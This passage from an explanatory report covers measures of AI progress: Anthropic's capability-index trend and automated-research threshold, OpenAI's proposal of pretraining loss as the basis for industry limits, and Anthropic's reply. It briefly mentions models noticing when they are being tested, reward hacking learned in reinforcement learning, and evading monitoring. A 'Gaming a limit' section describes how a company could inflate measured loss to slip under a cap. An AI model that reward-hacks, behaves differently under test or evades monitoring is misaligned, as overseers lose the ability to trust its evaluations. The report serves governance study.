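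The jump also looks smaller next to other companies' models. Todd cites an outside estimate that converts Anthropic's figures to the public index and puts Mythos Preview at about 161, roughly on the industry's trend. The estimate uses Anthropic's own scores, so it compares the model with a different trend but doesn't measure it independently. A company that has fallen behind can improve faster than its own trend without moving ahead of the industry's trend.

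Anthropic seems to have been catching up. In Epoch's data from the end of 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 149.9 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0. At 15.5 points a year, Anthropic was about three months behind. Points on the two indexes aren't the same size, but closing such a gap could explain a good part of Mythos Preview's lead over Anthropic's earlier trend.

Time horizons couldn't show whether the jump was real. If horizons had kept doubling every 131 days from Opus 4.6's roughly 12 hours, they would have reached about 17 hours by the time of Mythos Preview. Todd used the AECI to predict about 40 hours. METR's interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours, which includes both figures.

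### What caused the bend

A slope shows that measured results changed, but not why. The threshold in Anthropic's policy requires both a doubling and evidence that automated research caused it. The ratios ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, below and above the required doubling, so the decision depended on the cause.

Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI hadn't doubled the pace:

- Interviews with the people involved traced the gains it could identify to human research, with little help from the AI models of the time.
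- The slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models. It can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of its successors.
- Staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs computing power, so overall progress should speed up by less than a factor of 2.
- Several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution turned out, on investigation, to be smaller or different from what staff had first thought.

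The interviews are the most direct evidence of the cause, but they are also what Anthropic is "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details of the research are sensitive. Anthropic gave outside reviewers more information. The second argument is correct, but it makes the measure less useful as a warning. If a model's effect on research is visible only in later models, Anthropic may not learn that the threshold was crossed until after it has put the model to work.

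The third argument depends heavily on the assumed relationship between researchers' output and the pace of progress. Anthropic had observed a fourfold productivity gain and estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times as much, or about a 40-fold gain. If the pace rises with a fixed power of output, that power is about 0.19, because 40 to the power 0.19 is about 2. A fourfold gain would then make progress 1.3 times as fast. With a power of 0.5, as in the simple formula that Cotra used for research methods, the same gain would double the pace.

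Todd considers other explanations for the jump. It might be a fluke, Anthropic might have been catching up, or Anthropic might have used an unusually large amount of computing power for training. Mythos Preview cost customers about five times as much as the previous models, which suggests that it was about five times as large. A company can't keep making increases like that, so if this explanation is right, the trend should return to its old slope after a one-time jump. Todd finds these explanations more plausible than a large speed-up from AI, but can't rule out such a speed-up.

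A straight line wouldn't prove that AI had made no difference either. Suppose progress would have slowed from 15 points a year to 10 without AI, because the easy improvements had run out. If AI made research 1.5 times as fast, the index would still rise by 15 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing about a later Anthropic report, tentatively suggests that something like this may be happening. Separating AI's contribution from everything else requires examining how the company does its research.

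### How Anthropic has used the measure since

Anthropic decided in April that Mythos Preview hadn't crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. It relied most on its staff's daily experience with the model, which didn't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. The AECI played a smaller part, mainly as a warning sign that Anthropic then had to explain.

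This was still an improvement on the February report, which had no such measure. METR had found that report's case for very low risk inadequate. A trend line gives outsiders something more definite to examine than staff opinions, but they can't fully check it because most of the benchmarks are private.

By August Anthropic had shifted its emphasis from ratios around a breakpoint to each model's position relative to the trend. Its risk report that month placed the Opus models on the extrapolated line and the Mythos models several months ahead of it, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic still didn't think AI had caused the Mythos jump. An unreleased model for internal use, which the company's report calls Model 2, was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5, or about a month of progress.

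Model 2 also shows that a general index can miss what matters for this risk. CoBench tests whether a model can find the causes of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz suspects that the AECI understates Model 2's abilities because Anthropic meant the model for internal work and didn't give it the full range of general skills. If so, models could become much better at AI research with little change in the trend line.

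According to SiliconANGLE, Anthropic was "less confident" than before in its August assessment that progress hadn't yet doubled. It also described the threshold as a potential early warning, because it worries most about a far more extreme outcome, in which AI that automates AI research would produce the equivalent of at least a thousandfold increase in scale within a year.

The longer record favors the lower of April's two ratios. In its autumn assessment, METR reported a ratio of about 1.9, which is close to the 1.86 that Anthropic got by placing the break at Opus 4.5 and far below the 4.3 that depended on Mythos Preview alone. METR based its judgment that AI caused most of the speed-up on interviews and internal records, because the slope cannot show what caused it.

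## Pretraining loss as a measure for limiting AI development

The bends in the capability indexes are hard to interpret because the benchmarks behind them keep changing. In November 2026, OpenAI proposed tracking AI by pretraining loss, which is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of a text and involves no benchmark tasks. OpenAI also suggested that AI companies use pretraining loss to agree on limits to how far they develop their models.

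### Loss and perplexity

Companies train a language model in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns from a huge collection of text to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the ones before it. It does this by assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Later stages turn the model into an assistant or an agent. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well.

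Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives "chocolate" some probability of coming next. The loss for that token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability, and the loss for a whole text is the average over its tokens:

loss = average of −ln(probability given to the token that came next)

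perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model assigned probabilities of 50%, 25% and 80% to the three tokens in a text. The losses for these tokens are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22. Their average is 0.77, and the perplexity is e^0.77, or about 2.2. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both loss and perplexity.

Measuring pretraining loss doesn't require anyone to write questions or grade answers, because the next token of the text is always the right answer. A company only needs some text that the model hasn't seen. The measurement is also precise, since every token is a separate test. If the losses for single tokens had a standard deviation of 2 and were independent, the average over a million tokens would have a standard error of 0.002. Unlike a benchmark, the loss has no perfect score for models to reach. Even an ideal predictor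 couldn't predict every token of a new text with certainty, so the lowest possible loss is above zero, but no one knows its value.

### The curve OpenAI published

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026) argued for using loss as a shared measure. The essay starts from the link between prediction and compression. A program can store a token in one bit if the model gave it a probability of 50%, and in two bits if the model gave it 25%, so better predictions make smaller files. In Pachocki's view, the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from training such a compressor on a very large amount of data.

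Intelligence helps with compressing text because compression depends on predicting what comes next. It is easier to predict the next line of a program if you know what the program is supposed to do, or the next line of a proof if you follow the argument. Pachocki expects surprising new abilities to come mainly from progress on compression. Loss could then serve as a measure of general intelligence "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", which is an advantage if AI takes over more of the research.

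OpenAI has privately tracked pretraining loss since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, it has measured loss on some of its internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, and models began to resolve open mathematics problems at about 0.76. *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists fluent conversation and expert-level cybersecurity among the skills that appeared as loss fell.

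OpenAI matched those skills to the curve after the fact. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. The newer models also had better training after pretraining, so the curve can't show how much of each skill came from lower loss.

Its shape was a surprise too. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data, the same kind of analysis that Epoch AI had applied to its index. They found a break in February 2026:

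| Period | Fall in loss per year | Time to go from 0.76 to 0.70 at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 to early 2026 | 0.022 | 2.7 years |
| After February 2026 | 0.156 | 4.6 months |

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on Don't Worry About the Vase, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that pretraining loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The main exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Yet GPT-5, released in between, scored 24 points higher than GPT-4 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A company tracking only its pretraining loss would have missed most of this progress.

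The steep part covers less than a year, so it has the same weakness as the slope for Claude Mythos Preview. OpenAI acknowledges that it has only a small amount of held-out text. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape was an artifact of the measurement, partly because companies now train their models on more code, which would lower the loss on code in particular. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the curve corrects for this. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artifact but doesn't rule it out.

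If the bend is real, its cause is still unknown. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis instead of time, which would help show whether OpenAI used more compute on its newer models or found better ways to train them. A sevenfold faster fall in loss also doesn't mean that intelligence is growing seven times as fast. A loss of 0.70 has a definite meaning in bits per token, but equal reductions in loss may not produce equal gains in ability.

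### Common limits

Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" once loss falls to between 0.68 and 0.70, and The Rupture Brief reports that he thinks this could happen as early as 2027. If loss keeps falling at the recent rate, OpenAI could reach that range by then.

Pachocki acknowledges that loss can't be used to predict what the new capabilities will be, and warns that "we may not be testing for them today". He also expects the main current methods of checking a model's behavior to work less well, and models to become better at noticing when they are being tested. A limit on loss is meant for this situation, in which developers know that something will change but not what.

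Under the proposal, developers would adopt "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or programs read the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Further limits would follow. The essay doesn't specify where to set the first limit.

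Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman went further in *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes "relative to people". *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes the plan's two principles: the limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and developers must show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI's post doesn't name anyone to check compliance or propose a penalty for breaking the rules.

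Altman and Brockman recommend perplexity as the measure and call it OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ". The comparison is a little unfortunate because IQ is scored relative to people, with the average set at 100, while the loss scale has no human reference point. OpenAI can say that a model is at 0.76 and should stop at 0.70, but those numbers don't measure how far the model is above or below human ability.

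### People as next-token predictors

One remedy would be to have people predict text and measure their loss on the same scale as the models'. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, tried this with two online games. The participants were staff and advisers of their lab and members of a Facebook group.

In one game, 60 people worked through passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. At each step they guessed the next token and then saw the right one. They earned $30 an hour and made 18,530 guesses in total.

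| Predictor | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| All participants | 29% |
| The 38 who gave at least 50 answers | 30% |
| GPT-3 | 56% |

Even GPT-Neo-125M, a very small model, did better than every participant. Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, over about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

Part of the gap comes from the format, because people don't naturally think in tokens, which can be fragments of words. The website did stop them from entering impossible tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. It isn't clear that removing fragments caused this, because the filter also removes many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

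Loss depends on the probability that the predictor gave to the right token, so counting correct guesses doesn't measure it. A person can't write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, so in the other game 54 people saw a passage and two candidates for the next token, the real one and one supplied by a small language model. They then chose a probability, from 1% to 99%, that a given one was real.

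Comparisons like these are enough to work out a probability. If only three words could come next, and a person thinks that "tea" and "music" are each half as likely as "chocolate", the person's probability for "chocolate" is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), or 50%. With 50,000 tokens, nobody can make every comparison, so Shlegeris and colleagues sampled the more likely candidates and weighted the answers to correct for the sampling.

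The estimate is rough because it rests on 1,640 comparisons covering 120 passages and treats all participants as if they assigned the same probabilities. When the researchers tested the method on language models with known loss, it underestimated that loss by up to half a bit per token. But the gap between people and models was much larger than that, and underestimating loss makes people look better at prediction than they are. By both measures, people predicted text worse than small models such as GPT-2-large.

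Shlegeris and colleagues also explain the source of an earlier figure that was more favorable to humans. A 2020 presentation put human perplexity at about 12, against 20.5 for GPT-3. The human figure came from an earlier study in which people rated how human various sentences sounded, but did not predict any text themselves. The researchers fitted a curve to the ratings of weak language models and extended it far beyond them, to the point where sentences would sound fully human.

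A human-level threshold based on next-token prediction would therefore be useless for Altman and Brockman's purpose. A rule that AI must not exceed people at prediction would have forbidden the largest versions of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that models may win at this task because they store more general knowledge than people. They could still be poor at planning. Broad recall caused the same problem on the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's science axis.

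Nobody could apply the 2022 result to OpenAI's curve either, because the curve uses different text. Someone would have to find programmers who don't know OpenAI's code and have them guess it token by token. Those programmers would probably do worse than very old models too.

### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which calls Pachocki's essay a valuable contribution and publishes Anthropic's own loss curve. Loss falls over time in both companies' charts. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, considers loss an excellent research tool, for instance for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

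Each company measures loss on its own private code, and some code is more predictable than other code, so the companies' loss values can't be compared, only the slopes of their curves. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, as Davidmanheim (2026) noted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* on the day Pachocki's essay appeared. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token.

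The choice of tokenizer can greatly change the loss per token. If two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 300, but one splits it into 300 tokens and the other into 400, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.75. That difference is about as large as the one between GPT-3.5 and the models that resolved open mathematics problems.

This part of the problem is easy to solve by dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. Several OpenAI employees responded to the criticism by saying that such an adjustment wasn't hard and that the company hadn't made a specific proposal yet. It is harder to correct for companies measuring loss on different texts. An outside evaluator could keep one secret collection of text and measure every company's models on it, but would need access to the models straight after pretraining, which companies rarely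 give anyone.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses everything a model gains from later training. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, lists the OpenAI models he compares on the AECI, Anthropic's capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

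GPT-4o and o1 have the same pretraining loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the index, a gain that used to take Anthropic's models about a year. GPT-4.5 has a clearly lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet show the same pattern on a smaller scale, scoring 130, 133 and 140 at nearly the same loss.

If the AECI's benchmarks lean toward mathematics, coding and reasoning, as Lewis suspects of the public index, it will exaggerate the lead of reasoning models such as o1 and o3. But that bias would have to be enormous to account for a gap of 15 points. The table also provides some support for Pachocki. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both predate OpenAI's combining its main line with long reasoning, and the one with the lower loss scores 10 points higher. Loss seems to track ability fairly well among models with similar later training, but poorly otherwise.

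### Gaming a limit

Developers usually have a reason to make their models look better than they are. A limit based on pretraining loss would reverse this incentive, because a company whose model looked worse could keep training it. Kaplan points out that a company can alter its model's loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test.

In the crudest version, a company could build a model that always gives half of its probability to one meaningless token. Every correct token would then get half the probability it otherwise would, which adds ln 2, or 0.69, to the loss. A model with a true loss of 0.70 would have a measured loss of 1.39, far worse than GPT-3.5. The company could recover the model's full performance by ignoring that token in use. An inspector would catch this trick at once, but subtler ones might be hard to prove, especially on text that only the company can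 see.

Zach Stein-Perlman, responding to Davidmanheim, thought it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming the abilities a company cares about. Davidmanheim conceded that deliberate sabotage would be trivial but thought loss was still harder to game than most other plausible measures. Companies can unknowingly distort a benchmark by training for it, but they would have to make a model's predictions worse on purpose. That would be much more like fraud, and The Rupture Brief reports that Anthropic's reply mentions regulatory scrutiny as a possible deterrent.

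### What a cap would slow down

If a cap on pretraining kept companies from lowering their loss any further, they would put more money into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can make models harder to trust by teaching them reward hacking, which METR has to look for in its time horizon tests.

It is possible to estimate how much progress would get around a cap. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, examined 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Ivanov measured the loss of each underlying pretrained model in a way that doesn't depend on tokens, then fitted this formula:

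index score = constant + a × loss + b × release date

Here b is the number of points per year that models gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index when their loss stays the same. Its estimated value was 6.9 (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so progress at a fixed loss was about 52% as fast as progress overall (interval 35% to 75%). On these figures, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress, so a year's improvement would take nearly two years.

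The formula fitted well, with an R² of 0.90, and the result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web pages or a mixture, which also weakens Ord's suspicion about measuring loss on code. But the sample was only 19 models, and Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, particularly under a real cap. The companies behind these models were free to improve pretraining and divided their efforts accordingly. If pretraining were frozen, they would move researchers and computing power to later training, and progress there could speed up. It could also slow down if, as Raschka describes it, later training mostly brings out knowledge the model already gained in pretraining. OpenAI's models improved a great deal during the years when their loss hardly changed, which fits the more worrying possibility that progress in later training would speed up.

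Ivanov adds that halving the rate of progress may still be worthwhile, and may even be the right amount. But this would be a different policy from the one Altman and Brockman describe, because a cap on loss would slow AI down without holding it at any particular level relative to people.

### Other things to measure

Kaplan would combine several measures, which oaoage lists as a model's overall capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic also intends to share data with OpenAI and others and to keep working with outside evaluators. Kaplan describes the evidence behind all this as preliminary and circumstantial. Kaplan's measures add to those in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which cover the share of research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides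 its computing power.

Such a set is closer to what people are worried about, since loss doesn't measure whether a model can hide its intentions or run a research program. But almost every item on Anthropic's list is harder to measure than loss. METR's assessment inside Anthropic, for instance, still left a wide range of plausible values for the speed-up in research, and the AECI depends on private benchmarks that someone has to keep replacing. A company that wanted to stay below a threshold would have far more room to dispute these estimates than a loss value given to three decimal places.

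Most early commentators considered loss a useful additional measure, but not a complete one. METR's Ajeya Cotra welcomed the publication and called perplexity "a natural metric to track" in many possible schemes for slowing AI down. Mowshowitz asked Google and other developers to publish their figures too, even if outsiders could at first compare only models from the same company. He thought loss captured at most half the picture because it leaves out later training.

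Stein-Perlman was much more critical and rejected limiting what trained models can do. He argued that researchers would keep finding better methods while the limit was in force, so the first model after it could be a sudden jump in capability. He also doubted that anyone would soon find strong evidence that it was safe to resume, which Pachocki's milestones are supposed to provide. He would rather cap the computing power that companies may use, which would restrict their experiments as well as their finished models.

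A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, leaned the other way. A large part of the recent speed-up seems to come from using computing power more efficiently, and a cap on computing power doesn't limit those gains. Loss directly reflects efficiency gains in pretraining, because a method that gets more out of the same hardware lowers the loss. But if researchers make reinforcement learning more efficient, computing power and loss can both stay the same, and only tests of the finished model would reveal the improvement.
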